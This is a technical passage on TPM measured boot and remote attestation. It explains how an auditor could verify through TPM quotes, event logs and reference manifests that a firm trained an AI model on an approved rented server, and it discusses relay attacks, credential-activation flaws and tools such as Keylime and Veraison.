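Just before the first attempt to start an operating system, the firmware extends PCRs 0 to 7 with a *separator*, the hash of four bytes that are either all 00 or all FF in hexadecimal. The separator divides the log into events from before and after the hand-over to the operating system began. The Trusted Computing Group describes it as the point where firmware gives up control of the measurement process, which is slightly misleading because the firmware still hashes the loader into PCR 4 afterwards.

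Firmware can also use the separator to keep a secret from the operating system. It seals the secret to the value that a PCR has just before it adds the separator. Later software cannot return the PCR to that value, so the TPM will not release the secret.

The profile puts the separator into all eight registers at the same time, but TianoCore's code extends it into PCR 7 earlier, as soon as it has recorded the Secure Boot policy. The code may have to check a driver's signature before the boot manager starts, and the separator has to come between the policy and the record of which key approved the driver. Replay works with either order, but a verifier that predicts the final value of PCR 7 from the profile alone could get it wrong.

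If the firmware cannot measure the first block, the main firmware or the built-in drivers, it has to use a similar event to *cap* PCRs 0 to 7, extending each with the hash of the number 1. Otherwise malicious code could extend the untouched registers with the hashes of a clean start-up, just as it could with a bank the firmware had neglected. If the firmware can't apply the cap, it should cut off access to the TPM, reboot, disable the machine or do something equivalent.

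### Static and dynamic chains

The chain described so far is static, meaning that it begins at reset and runs through all of the firmware. A dynamic launch begins a second chain in PCR 17 on a machine that is already running. The Trusted Computing Group treats the two chains as independent. They share the TPM, but otherwise each depends only on its own root of trust, unless a manufacturer's design links them. The platform certificate should disclose any such link.

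A dynamic launch just before training would give the auditor less software to evaluate and a record from shortly before the run, instead of from a reboot that may have happened months earlier. However, the PFP leaves the use of PCRs 17 to 22 to the operating system that the launch starts, so the auditor would need that system's documentation to interpret them. The firmware's measurements of the server's graphics processors (GPUs), if it took any, are in the static chain, so the auditor would probably need the static record as well.

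### GPUs and other attached devices

On a GPU server, most training computation happens on devices that run their own firmware. The server's main processor never executes that firmware, and hashing a device's driver gives no information about the firmware.

The PFP covers such devices through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF. At start-up, the server's firmware requests the device's certificates and checks them. It then sends a nonce, which the device signs to prove it holds the matching private key. Finally, the firmware requests the device's measurements, again sending a nonce and receiving a signature. For an add-in device, firmware measurements go into PCR 2 and configuration measurements into PCR 3. For a device built into the motherboard, they go into PCRs 0 and 1 respectively.

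The firmware records the device's certificates in one of the TPM's named storage slots and the nonces in another. The certificates can contain serial numbers. The auditor needs the certificates and the nonces, along with the quote, to check the device's signatures independently.

Many devices support only part of SPDM or none of it. The profile therefore defines a set of results that the firmware can record:

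| What the firmware finds | Recorded result | Device's data in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid certificates and signatures, from an issuer on the server's list | AUTH_SUCCESS | Yes |
| The same, but from an issuer not on the list | AUTH_NO_AUTHORITY | Yes |
| Valid certificates and signed measurements, but no support for the nonce challenge | AUTH_NO_BINDING | Yes |
| No certificates, or no signed measurements | AUTH_FAIL_NO_SIG | No |
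| Invalid certificates or signatures | AUTH_FAIL_INVALID | No |
| No SPDM support | AUTH_NO_SPDM | Only if the manufacturer has its own method |

None of these results stops the machine from starting. The auditor uses them to decide, for example, whether to accept a GPU whose issuer is missing from the server's list but present on the auditor's own.

SPDM measurements have weaknesses as evidence about the GPUs. The device measures itself, so the auditor has to trust a root of trust inside the device as well as the one in the server. The measurements can also go out of date. An administrator may be able to update a device's firmware while the operating system is running, and PCRs 2 and 3 will not change until the next start.

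The bigger problem is that the profile only recommends these measurements. The Trusted Computing Group says it may require them in a future version, and TianoCore's guide contains only a prototype of the code. A server can therefore comply with version 1.06 without any GPU measurements in its PCRs. The auditor would then have to rely on attestation reports from the GPUs themselves.

### Management controllers

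The PFP treats the baseboard management controller differently because it works independently of the main processor. It calls such a component a *non-host platform*, as distinct from a peripheral, which only responds to requests from the host. A GPU would normally count as a peripheral under this definition, however powerful it is.

Under the profile, a non-host platform must not prevent the machine's true state from being measured or reported. Firmware must also try to detect the controller and, if it succeeds, record details such as the controller's type and version in PCR 0. The rules for the controller's own code are looser. If only the server's firmware can update the controller, the firmware should hash that code into PCR 0. If anyone else can update it, the hash belongs in PCR 2, though the wording ("if measured") does not make clear whether the measurement is compulsory.

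TianoCore leaves all these measurements to modules that each manufacturer writes, so the auditor may learn that a controller exists but not what it was running. This is a serious gap on a rented server, because the provider's staff administer the machine through that controller.

### What the record can leave out

Taken literally, the first premise is false on every machine that relies on its first firmware block for measurement. That block must record its version, but hashing its contents is optional, and either way the record comes from the block itself. The PFP therefore requires that only the manufacturer can change the block. A processor that measures the block from outside provides better evidence, but the auditor must then trust the processor's own built-in code, so a smaller part remains unmeasured.

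Beyond the first block, the PFP permits several gaps, most of which leave a trace. An owner may switch measurement off entirely, but the firmware must then disable the TPM. An owner may also switch off some optional measurements in PCR 1, and on such machines the firmware must record which ones are on. A loader not written for measured boot may load further code without measuring it. The loader's own hash still appears in PCR 4, so a verifier can reject a loader known to do this.

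A measurement that the manufacturer never implemented leaves no trace. The PFP requires firmware to measure any microcode update it loads, but TianoCore's guide says the project's processor module has no example of this and that each platform has to do it. The same is true of most settings in the set-up screen, and of the event that firmware should record when someone turns off the protection that keeps attached devices from reading memory freely. A manufacturer that adopts the public code and adds nothing could omit all of these, and its event log would still replay correctly.

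The record can also be complete but misleading. Suppose a server tries to start from a USB stick, fails and then starts normally from its disk. PCR 4 will record the stick's loader, an apparent failure and the usual loader. The Trusted Computing Group warns that code which runs first can add its own events, so a malicious loader could fake both its failure and the normal start that seems to follow. The verifier therefore has to judge every program in the log, including those that appear to have failed.

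Finally, genuine code can have bugs, as the BlackLotus case showed, and a bug can let unmeasured instructions run. For example, a loader might mishandle a malformed settings file. If an attacker plants such a file, the firmware hashes the loader as usual, but the loader then reads the file and runs the attacker's instructions, which nothing has measured. A verifier can use the loader's hash to reject a version with a publicly known flaw, but the hash does not help against an undiscovered one.

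### TPMSpy: checking the record on running systems

In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) looked at what operating systems actually send to the TPM, rather than what they should measure according to documents. They wanted evidence independent of the event log because the system under test produces that log. Attackers have also reset some TPMs without restarting the computer and then extended them with clean values, so that a false log matches the quote.

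TPMSpy is a relay program that sits between an operating system running in a virtual machine and that machine's software TPM. It passes on every command and keeps a copy, and the guest system needs no modification. Comparing the copy with the guest's log reveals any event that someone dropped, added, altered or reordered, even if the guest is compromised, provided that the host is honest. Among the alternatives, a probe on the TPM's bus requires physical access to each machine, tracing tools inside Linux miss whatever happens before the kernel starts, and formal proofs so far cover only isolated components of a PC's start-up.

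Most of the experiments used NixOS, a Linux distribution that makes it easy to rebuild old configurations. Lacko and Švenda tested versions 245 to 258 of systemd, the software that starts services on most major Linux distributions, and booted each version 1,000 times. They also captured Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11.

For the measurements that belong in the firmware's event log, the log matched the captured commands. But the operating system logs some measurements elsewhere. The Linux kernel keeps a separate log of the file measurements it adds to PCR 10, and systemd keeps one of the measurements its services add to PCRs 11 and 15. Before version 255, systemd wrote its entries only to the general system journal. A verifier that replays only the firmware's log will therefore compute the wrong values for these registers, even on a healthy machine.

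From 2016, systemd's boot loader hashed the kernel's command line, the list of options the kernel receives at start-up, into PCR 8, but the manual did not mention this until version 248, in 2021. Version 251 moved the measurement to PCR 12, so a routine upgrade could change both PCRs on a server whose kernel options had stayed the same.

A Fedora 43 setup meant to activate more of systemd's measurements lacked the one expected in PCR 12 and one of those expected in PCR 15. The missing PCR 12 measurement may be harmless, because the setup packs the kernel and command line into a single image, parts of which are measured into PCR 11. But an auditor who had based a policy on the manual would have rejected the machine or, worse, assumed that PCR 12 covered options it did not.

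According to the paper's abstract, such inconsistencies prevent reliable remote attestation. That seems too strong for the scattered logs, because an auditor who knows about all of them can request them. But the inconsistencies do mean that the auditor needs to know which distribution and version the rented server ran, and how the firm configured it, to learn much from the values in PCRs 8 to 15.

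The study leaves the firmware's part of the premise mostly untested. Lacko and Švenda recorded PCRs 0 to 7 but did not interpret them, because firmware makers rarely document what they measure. A virtual machine does not run a server manufacturer's firmware in any case. TPMSpy also cannot detect unmeasured components, since they send no commands to the TPM. Lacko and Švenda suggest working out the expected measurements from source code, or checking that every piece of code in memory was measured before it ran.

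With closed firmware on a rented server, the auditor can do neither. The strongest safe version of premise 1 is then that the PCRs record whatever each trusted stage was built to measure, and the auditor has to rely on the manufacturer's account of how much that covers.

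## How a TPM signs its record and proves its identity

A remote auditor can't trust PCR values unless a TPM has signed them, because anybody can type out a list of plausible hashes. The auditor also needs to know that the signature comes from a genuine TPM and that this TPM is in the rented server. Cryptography inside the TPM can establish that it is genuine, but somebody who knows where the TPM is must confirm its location.

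### Why the identity key does not sign

A TPM's maker certifies its endorsement key (EK), but most TPMs can't sign PCR values with that key. The EK is usually a decryption key, so other people encrypt data with its public half and the TPM decrypts the data with the private half. The TPM therefore has to generate a separate attestation key (AK) to sign quotes, as Cochavi Gorelik and colleagues note. Older documents call the AK an attestation identity key, and Microsoft's *Glossary* describes it as a key pair that can substitute for the EK as the TPM's identity.

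TPMs use separate EKs and AKs mainly for privacy. An EK normally lasts as long as the TPM, so if it signed every attestation, two organisations that compared their records could recognise the same machine. A TPM can instead use a different AK for each organisation, and a certificate authority can certify an AK without revealing the TPM's EK. The server can also hide its EK from the authority by sending several other genuine EK certificates along with its own. The authority then encrypts the same challenge to each EK and learns only that one of those TPMs answered.

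This privacy is a problem for the auditor, who wants to know exactly which TPM signed. The auditor should therefore check the EK directly and send the challenge only to that EK, or use an authority that discloses the EK.

Some TPMs also have an EK that can sign. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025), such an EK can certify an AK directly. The ML-KEM EKs in the newest TPM profile cannot do this because ML-KEM only establishes shared secrets.

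### Restricted keys

A TPM will sign data for any program that has permission to use one of its signing keys, so the firm could write a false quote in the right format and ask the TPM to sign it.

To prevent this, a TPM begins every statement about its own state with the same four bytes, FF 54 43 47 in hexadecimal, the last three of which spell "TCG". An AK also has the *restricted* attribute, which limits it to signing hashes that the TPM computed. When a program gives the TPM outside data to hash, the TPM checks the first four bytes. If they match the marker, the TPM withholds the ticket that the program needs to sign the hash with the AK, so the firm can use its AK to sign an invoice but not a forged quote.

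The auditor has to check both that the signed data starts with the marker and that the key is restricted. A genuine TPM can also hold unrestricted signing keys, and whoever controls one can use it to sign a forged quote, so a quote signed with such a key is only as reliable as that person. The auditor should also check that the key has the *fixedTPM* attribute, which means that nobody can copy the key out of the TPM that created it.

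### Credential activation

So far the auditor has a certified EK that cannot sign and an AK that can sign but has no certificate. Credential activation shows that both keys are in the same TPM. It uses the AK's *name*, which is a hash of the key's public part, including its attributes.

1. The server sends the auditor its EK certificate and the public part of its AK.
2. The auditor follows the certificate chain to the TPM's maker, checks the AK's attributes and computes its name.
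3. The auditor chooses a random secret, and also a random seed that only the EK's private half can recover. From the seed and the AK's name, the auditor derives a key and encrypts the secret with it. The auditor then adds a check value that also depends on the name.
4. The server gives this package to its TPM, with both keys loaded. The TPM recovers the seed, takes the name of the AK it actually holds and repeats the calculation. If the check value matches, it returns the secret.
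5. The server sends the secret to the auditor, who now accepts the AK.

The calculation in the third step is

K1 = KDF(seed, "STORAGE", name)

C = Encrypt(K1, secret)

K2 = KDF(seed, "INTEGRITY")

check = HMAC(K2, C || name)

where KDF is a function that derives keys from a secret value, and HMAC is a hash that only somebody with the key can compute.

Suppose the firm made its AK with a program on a laptop. The package then contains that key's name, but the TPM does not hold the key's private half, so it should not return the secret. If the firm loads a different key that the TPM does hold, the name changes and the check value no longer matches. The firm also can't skip the check by decrypting the package some other way, because the EK is a restricted key and, according to the reference page *TPM2_ActivateCredential*, the TPM's ordinary RSA decryption command would not accept it.

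Activation convinces only the auditor who runs it, because the auditor chose the secret and could have written the whole transcript without a TPM. A court examining the case years later would need a certificate for the AK, signed by the auditor or an authority, and would have to trust the signer.

### TPMs that activate keys they do not hold

Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (August 2026) disclosed a flaw that two Intel researchers had found in the group's reference code, which manufacturers base their TPMs on. The flaw affects every version of the code up to 184, which dates from 2025. On an affected TPM, an attacker can complete credential activation for a key even when only its public half is in the TPM. The private half can be in ordinary software, where nothing enforces the restricted attribute, so the attacker can sign a quote containing any PCR values.

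The attacker needs administrator rights on the machine. This requirement gives a bank some protection against outsiders, but a firm that rents a whole server already has those rights. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists AMD and Intel as affected. On 12 August, the status of 31 of its 37 organisations was still unknown, including the chip makers Infineon and Nuvoton and the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

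Without waiting for new firmware, the auditor can replace activation with the protocol from Trusted Computing Group's 2025 document, as the group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) recommends. The auditor generates a temporary HMAC key and encrypts it so that only the EK can import it. The TPM then uses this key to certify the AK. The certification includes the AK's name and its *qualified name*, which also depends on the keys above the AK in the TPM. If the two are equal, the AK's private half is outside the TPM, and the auditor rejects the AK. The certification also includes the TPM's firmware version, so the auditor can reject TPMs without the fix. The protocol takes no more messages than activation.

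An authority that cannot change its protocol can derive the seed with a new label, but only repaired TPMs accept that label. The HMAC method also works on TPMs that have not yet been updated.

A second flaw affects RSA endorsement keys. An attacker can work out the auditor's secret by timing how long the TPM takes to decrypt specially chosen messages, using roughly one decryption for each bit. The Trusted Computing Group suggests a deadline as one defence. If a TPM needs 100 milliseconds per decryption and the auditor allows 100 seconds, the attacker gets 1,000 attempts, too few to recover half of a 2,048-bit padded message. Elliptic-curve keys do not have this flaw, so an auditor who can choose should use one.

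These flaws also weaken older records. The auditor can run the new check on an existing AK only while somebody still has access to the TPM and the key. If the firm gave up its server in June 2026 and the authority had used ordinary activation, nobody can use a later firmware update to show that the AK was genuine.

### The fields of a quote

A quote is a short data structure with a signature. Each field rules out a different deception.

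| Field | Contents | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | FF 54 43 47 | With a restricted key, a statement composed outside the TPM |
| Type | A code meaning "quote" | Some other TPM statement, such as a key certification, posing as a quote |
| Signer | The AK's qualified name | Confusion about which key signed |
| Requester's data | Usually a nonce | An old quote, if the nonce is fresh |
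| Clock | Milliseconds for which the TPM has had power | Two quotes presented in the wrong order |
| Reset and restart counters | Counts of reboots, and of interruptions such as sleep | A hidden reboot or sleep between two quotes |
| Firmware version | The version the TPM is running | An unnoticed ordinary firmware update |
| PCR selection | The bank and the register numbers | A weaker bank, or a missing register |
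| PCR digest | A hash of the selected values, joined together | Altered PCR values |

The quote contains a hash of the PCR values but not the values themselves. The server sends those separately, along with the event log, and neither needs a signature. The auditor hashes the values and compares the result with the hash in the signed quote, then replays the log to check that it produces the same values.

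The clock field restarts from zero when an owner clears the TPM, and an administrator can move it forward, so it does not give the calendar date. The firmware reports its own version, so malicious firmware could report a false one. If the AK is outside the group of keys derived from the EK's seed, the TPM also disguises the counters and the firmware version by adding an offset to them. The offset is constant for each key, so an auditor can compare two quotes from one AK but cannot read the true values. It is simpler to require an AK from the EK's group.

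### The auditor's exchange

In the running example, the auditor arrives weeks after training, too late to do any of this. Suppose instead that the firm calls in the auditor before training starts.

1. The cloud provider tells the auditor which server it has assigned to the firm and gives the auditor that server's EK public key.
2. The server creates an AK. The auditor checks the EK certificate, compares the EK with the provider's record and enrols the AK, preferably with the HMAC method.
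3. Just before training, the auditor sends a nonce (a fresh random value) and names the PCRs and the bank that the quote should cover.
4. The TPM signs the quote. The server returns it with the PCR values and every relevant log, including those that the operating system keeps.
5. The auditor checks the signature and each field, recomputes the digest and replays the logs. Whether the recorded software is acceptable is a separate judgement.
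6. When training ends, the auditor sends a new nonce and repeats the third, fourth and fifth steps.

The second quote shows whether the start-up record covers the whole run. Suppose the reset counter is 41 in both quotes, and the clock reads 5,000,000 milliseconds in the first and 264,200,000 in the second. The server then ran for 259,200,000 milliseconds, or 72 hours, without rebooting. If the second counter were 42, the server could have started different software for part of those three days and then returned to the approved system.

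The nonce ensures that the signature is recent, but the signed start-up measurements can be old, and they do not change if an intruder later alters the running system in memory.

An auditor who can't take part live can still learn roughly when the TPM signed a quote, provided the firm takes two steps at the time. The firm could use an unpredictable public number as the nonce, such as a hash of that day's closing share prices, and deposit the quote with an independent archive the same evening. The TPM must then have signed after the prices were published that afternoon and before the archive received the quote that evening.

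### What the requester's data shows

The TPM copies the requester's data into the quote without interpreting it. The field for this data holds about one hash, so software can include more by hashing the nonce together with a longer statement and submitting the result.

If the firm's statement names dataset D as the training data, a valid quote shows that somebody with access to the AK submitted those bytes after the auditor chose the nonce, and that the PCRs had the reported values when the TPM signed. It does not show that the firm trained on D, because the TPM would also have signed a statement naming a different dataset. The same limit applies to schemes that put hashes of a model's inputs and outputs in this field.

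A quote's extraData field, which holds bytes supplied by the caller, is better evidence when the measured software controls what goes into it. Suppose the PCRs identify a program that hashes every file it reads for training, and the operating system stops all other programs from using the AK. The auditor can then infer from the program's design that the bytes are the hash of the data it read. This inference depends on the program and operating system behaving as described, because the signature shows only that the bytes and the PCR values belong together.

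### The relay attack

Suppose the firm has two servers, one running the approved software and the other running an altered training program. The auditor sends a nonce to the altered server, which forwards it to the approved one. The approved server's TPM signs a quote, and the altered server passes this back as its own. The signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and every PCR value is correct, but the quote describes the wrong computer. Credential activation doesn't prevent this, because the altered server can forward that challenge too.

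Parno's 2008 paper *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* named this the cuckoo attack. In Parno's version, a user wants to check the PC in front of her, and malware on it relays her messages to a TPM in the attacker's possession. Parno wrote the user's assumptions in formal logic and derived the contradiction that the PC is both trusted and untrusted. He traced it to the assumption that a TPM is in a computer if the computer reports that it is.

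Timing can't be used to detect the relay. Parno found that TPMs of the time took half a second or more to identify themselves, with considerable variation. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in just 100 milliseconds, and a relay between two servers in the same building would add far less delay than the normal variation.

An attacker who had extracted the private key from their own TPM could run a software copy of that TPM on the altered server, so cutting the server off from the network would not be enough either.

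### Tying the TPM to the server

The remaining defences replace the computer's own claim about its TPM with better evidence.

A *platform certificate*, signed by the server's manufacturer, links an EK to a particular machine. The Trusted Computing Group relies on these certificates to show that the expected TPM is in the expected device. Parno objected that certificates from a third party only move the problem, because the third party must first find out which TPM is in the machine. This objection is weaker when the manufacturer issues the certificate, because it installs the TPM on its own production line. But the certificate describes the server as it left the factory, so if a technician replaces a discrete TPM, the server needs a new certificate.

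Physically binding the TPM to the machine, as in an integrated TPM, keeps the certificate accurate but does not by itself prevent a relay, which forwards messages without moving the TPM. Parno preferred a dedicated socket that lets a handheld device talk directly to the TPM. This would stop the relay, but it needs new hardware and a person standing at the machine. Among the remedies that seemed practical to deploy, he chose a hash of the TPM's public key printed as text on the case. In a data centre, the provider's staff would have to read the label to the auditor, who would then rely on the provider's word.

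The auditor may as well rely on the provider's inventory records from the start. If the provider records the EK of each server at installation, the auditor can compare that record with the EK in the exchange and immediately reject a quote relayed from the firm's second server. This takes little effort and is probably the best defence against a dishonest tenant, though it offers no protection against a dishonest provider. The defence is stronger if the provider made the record before the firm became a customer, when the provider had no reason to falsify it for this case.

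The firm could also get around it simply by renting the server, starting the approved software, leaving the machine idle and training the model somewhere else. The EK would match the inventory, and the quote would accurately describe the rented server. No certificate or inventory can reveal this, because the TPM is where it should be.

*Attested channel keys* address this by linking the results to the measured software. The approved software generates a key pair, keeps the private half secret and submits a hash of the public half, together with the nonce, as the requester's data. It later signs the hash of the final weights with the private key. An altered server cannot produce that signature, and the approved software will sign only weights that it trained, so it matters much less which machine the auditor was talking to. Standards for this kind of link are still developing. For example,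 an internet draft that Tschofenig (2026) co-wrote defines a way to bind the key that signs a certificate request to an attestation token.

The defence fails if the firm can choose the requester's data. The firm could generate the key pair on the altered server, log in to the approved one as administrator and ask its TPM for a quote containing the public key's hash. A better design keeps the signing key inside the TPM, with a policy that allows its use only while chosen PCRs hold approved values. The policy is part of the key's name, so the auditor can check it when the AK certifies the key. But any program on the approved server with access to the key could still ask the TPM to sign with it, so the approved software has to keep the firm's own administrators out.

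Premise 2 is therefore fairly secure against a dishonest firm if the provider is honest, the TPM's firmware is sound and the auditor enrolled the AK with the newer checks. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the record is genuine and came from the server the firm rented. Whether the record also shows that the firm trained the model there depends on what the software on that server measured.

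## How a verifier decides whether a measured state is acceptable

A valid quote and an event log that replays correctly give the verifier a reliable list of digests, but the verifier must also know which digests belong to good software. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Integrity Measurement* (2020), a draft for public comment, calls measurements alone "an insufficient basis for a trust decision" because they show what is running on a machine, and the verifier also needs to know what should be running.

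### From quote to verdict

Comparing the two is called appraisal. For the rented server, it goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier checks the quote's signature, nonce and other fields. It also checks the signatures and expiry dates on its reference values (the approved measurements).
2. It replays the event log against the quoted PCR values.
3. It looks for each event's digest among the reference values.
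4. It adds relevant facts that the server cannot measure, such as a laboratory's certification of this firmware version.
5. It applies a policy, for example that Secure Boot must be on and every driver must match a reference value.
6. It issues a signed result.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the matching steps in detail. The verifier keeps a list of claims about the server and labels each claim with the party that asserts it. If the log contains digest D for the main firmware, the verifier enters that claim under the server's authority. If the manufacturer's reference values also contain D, the verifier adds the manufacturer's authority. Otherwise the claim stays on the list under the server's authority alone.

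A digest without a match is therefore not automatically a failure. The draft lets whoever runs the verifier set the policy for what happens next. A policy that only checks for the approved firmware, loader and kernel would pass a server that had loaded all three plus a malicious driver. To catch the driver, the policy must also reject events that match nothing.

### Manifests from manufacturers

The company that built a component is usually the best source of its reference values. It can list the measurements it expects in a signed file called a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM). For machines that follow the PC Client firmware profile, Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines three ways to supply these measurements.

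| Format | What the signer supplies | Consequence for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| PCR values | Final values, for at least PCRs 0–7 | A mismatch shows which register changed, but not why |
| Full event log (the default) | Every expected event, for at least PCRs 0–7 | The verifier can find the component that changed |
| Partial event log | Only the events the signer vouches for | Different companies can cover different parts of the server |

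The partial format exists because a full log makes one signer responsible for everything in it. Even a new boot order would require a new manifest, and the signer would have to vouch again for components it may be unable to check. With partial logs, the server's manufacturer can sign the values for the firmware while a reseller signs those for the network card it added. If their values conflict, the verifier's local policy determines which signer's values to use.

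Manufacturers must put the manifest on the server's boot partition. An intruder can't alter it without invalidating the signature, but could delete it or replace it with an older, validly signed one. The auditor should therefore download the manifest from the manufacturer. The server's platform certificate can contain the address.

These manifests cover only start-up, so they contain nothing about the training program. The specification calls for operating system developers to supply values for PCRs 8 to 15, but states that this may not be practical when a system loads its drivers in parallel. The drivers may finish loading in a different order each time, which changes the PCR values.

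### CoRIM

The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a newer, compact binary format that holds certifications and test results as well as reference values. It can carry an expiry date and several signatures, and a companion list can identify the entries that are currently active. It also allows conditions other than an exact match. For example, a manufacturer can give its firmware a security version number that it raises when it fixes a serious flaw, and the manifest can require a number of 7 or higher.

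CoRIM is close to becoming a standard. The twelfth draft, by Birkholz and colleagues and dated 1 November 2026, is in its working group's final round of comments. The Trusted Computing Group has already published a binding, dated 26 August 2026, that sets extra requirements for CoRIM manifests describing individual components, such as an add-in card.

Manufacturers are also using the specification before it is final. NVIDIA (2025) bases the manifests for its networking products on the sixth draft, so a verifier has to identify which draft a file follows. Software for checking manifests supports fewer formats than software for writing them. NSA's *RIM Tool* can produce PC Client, component and CoRIM manifests, but HIRS, the verifier it works with, so far processes only PC Client manifests.

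A manufacturer's published reference values may cover only part of the start-up record. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes values for each software and firmware release, but only for PCRs that stay the same across machines and configurations. NVIDIA can't predict a customer's boot order, so the auditor needs another source for the remaining registers.

### Values recorded from a clean machine

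The usual alternative is to start a machine assumed to be clean and record its measurements. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, includes a tool that turns a machine's boot log into a reference policy. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* tells administrators to run the tool on the system they want to monitor.

Recording reference values from the rented server itself works well for detecting later changes, but it doesn't show that the server was clean to begin with. If the server already had malicious firmware, the tool would record that firmware's digest as the reference, and the server would pass every later check. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* recommends recording reference values in a secure environment, ideally on a computer with no network connection. Keylime can also compute file digests from a Linux distribution's package repository, so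 the auditor relies on the distribution instead of one machine's history.

Neither option is much use for a server's firmware, which the auditor can't install on a spare computer. The auditor could ask for logs from many servers of the same model and look for outliers. This might reveal an implant in one server, but not an implant the provider had installed in all of them.

### Keylime, Veraison and attestation tokens

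Keylime handles attestation from collecting evidence to acting on the result. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes its four parts. An agent on the monitored server collects quotes and logs. A registrar tracks the agents' identities, and a verifier repeatedly appraises their evidence for as long as the server runs. The tenant, a command-line tool, lets an operator manage the machines. If a server fails appraisal, the verifier sends a revocation notice so that other systems can stop trusting it.

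Veraison, another open-source project, provides only the verifier's side. One of its services takes in reference values and endorsements, and another appraises evidence that other programs have collected. Plug-ins support different kinds of hardware, so one installation can appraise evidence from TPMs and other attestation systems. Birkholz and colleagues list Veraison as an implementation of CoRIM.

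Who configures the appraisal software matters more to the auditor than which software it is. According to Keylime's *Use Measured Boot*, the operator supplies the policy that the verifier evaluates. If the operator is the firm or the cloud provider, a pass means only that the server met that party's own requirements. The auditor should run a separate verifier, or at least obtain the policy and all the evidence.

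A verifier can deliver its result as an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed set of claims in a standard format. The same format can carry raw evidence, as in the Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, so a valid signature does not mean that anyone has judged the token's contents. Veraison uses a version of the format made for results, which identifies the verifier, gives a verdict such as "affirming", "warning" or "contraindicated", and has a field that identifies the policy. The auditor should insist on that field, because "affirming" means little without knowing which policy the verifier applied.

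The auditor should keep the evidence too, because a stored "affirming" token is not enough to repeat an appraisal. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes storing past attestations so an auditor can replay them later, including under different assumptions. Suppose the server passes in February and someone discloses a flaw in its loader in March. With the stored quote and logs, the auditor can repeat February's appraisal using March's list.

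### A firmware update that changes PCR 0

Suppose the cloud provider has 1,000 identical servers and their manufacturer releases a firmware update. PCR 0 records the version of the first firmware block, the main firmware and the separator. In the toy register used earlier, where x' = (7x + 3d + 1) mod 101, let the old digests be 5, 20 and 1. The register starts at 0, goes to 16, then 72, and ends at 3. The update changes the first two digests to 6 and 30, so the register goes to 19, then 22, and ends at 57.

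Suppose a provider updates the firmware on 400 of its 1,000 servers on the first night, which changes their measured value from 3 to 57. If the verifier accepts only 3, the 400 updated servers fail even though they are healthy. If it accepts only 57, the other 600 fail instead. Accepting both values avoids these false alarms, but someone has to remove 3 from the list once the update is complete. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall the old firmware, with its flaws, and the server would still pass.

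Timing also causes confusion because, as Intel notes, boot measurements change only when a machine restarts. If a server has a new kernel on disk but is still running the old one, its quote will correctly show the old one and won't match an inventory of installed versions.

A verifier that uses a *list of exact values* rejects any state not on the list. The check is simple, but the list grows quickly if each entry describes a whole machine. Three approved firmware versions, four loaders and five kernels can produce 60 combinations. Red Hat warns that the policies its tool generates from a machine's current state are so strict that kernel and system updates make attestation fail.

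A *policy over individual log events* would need only 12 digests for the same fleet, one for each approved component. It can ignore the boot order and require Secure Boot to be on. Keylime's documentation recommends starting from one machine's log and generalizing the resulting policy to a group of machines. But an attacker could hide something in any event the policy ignores, and the policy may also accept untested combinations of components.

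With a *signed policy*, the verifier accepts any state that a chosen authority has approved, and the authority can approve more without anyone reconfiguring the verifier. Old policies then become a problem because their signatures remain valid. *PS-UIE* (2026), a system that controls which programs may run inside a protected virtual machine, puts an epoch number in each signed policy package so that it can refuse a policy older than the one it already has.

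TPMs have a similar mechanism for keys. If software may use the key that signs the final weights only while PCR 0 holds 3, the firmware update that changes the value to 57 makes the key unusable. The TPM Library's TPM2_PolicyAuthorize command lets the key depend on an authority's public key instead of a fixed PCR value, so the authority can sign an approval for 57. The authority could also approve a malicious state later, so the auditor needs to know who holds its private key. Withdrawing the approval for 3 requires an additional check, such as a counter in the TPM.

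### False alarms and stale references

*PRA-TLS* reports that Ruffin and colleagues tested Keylime with the Linux kernel's file measurement system and found that unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. They also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers escape detection. Generating the policy dynamically instead of relying on a fixed list reduced these problems. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (Sturmann and Peters, 2025) still lists policy generation and update handling among the gaps in real deployments.

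Operators publish few figures on how often false alarms occur, but even a low rate can make alarms hard to act on. Suppose 5 of 10,000 servers are compromised and the verifier catches all of them, while 1 per cent of the healthy servers fail because of stale references. The operator then gets about 105 alarms, of which fewer than 5 per cent are real.

A fast automatic response makes false alarms more disruptive. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected an unlisted script in under a second, and the other servers had cut off the affected machine about three seconds after the violation. That speed is valuable against an intruder, but if the script had been part of a routine update, the same response could have ended a 72-hour training run. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a bad attestation signal can cause AI hardware worth millions to be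 wrongly condemned, and that a large AI supercomputer needs almost every component to work.

Operators under this pressure may be tempted to record the server's current measurements as the new reference, which stops the alarm whether an update or an attack caused it. The auditor should therefore ask for the latest reference list, its history, and the reason for each addition.

Verifiers can also fail to reject machines they should not trust. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-3674* (2023) records a flaw in Keylime's verifier, which logged an error when a quote's signature was invalid but did not mark the machine as untrusted. An operator who looked only at the machine's status would have missed the problem.

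### Property attestation

The auditor often doesn't care which firmware version a server runs, as long as it has no known serious flaw. *Property attestation* tests whether a system has a stated property rather than one exact configuration.

In ordinary attestation, the verifier checks that a measured state m is in a set R of reference values. In a simple form of property attestation, an authority A signs a statement that every state in a set S has property P. If the verifier accepts A's judgement about P, it checks that m is in S and concludes that the system has P. In the fleet example, S might be {3, 57} and P might be "has no publicly known serious flaw". If someone finds such a flaw in the old firmware, A must withdraw the statement and sign a new one for {57}.

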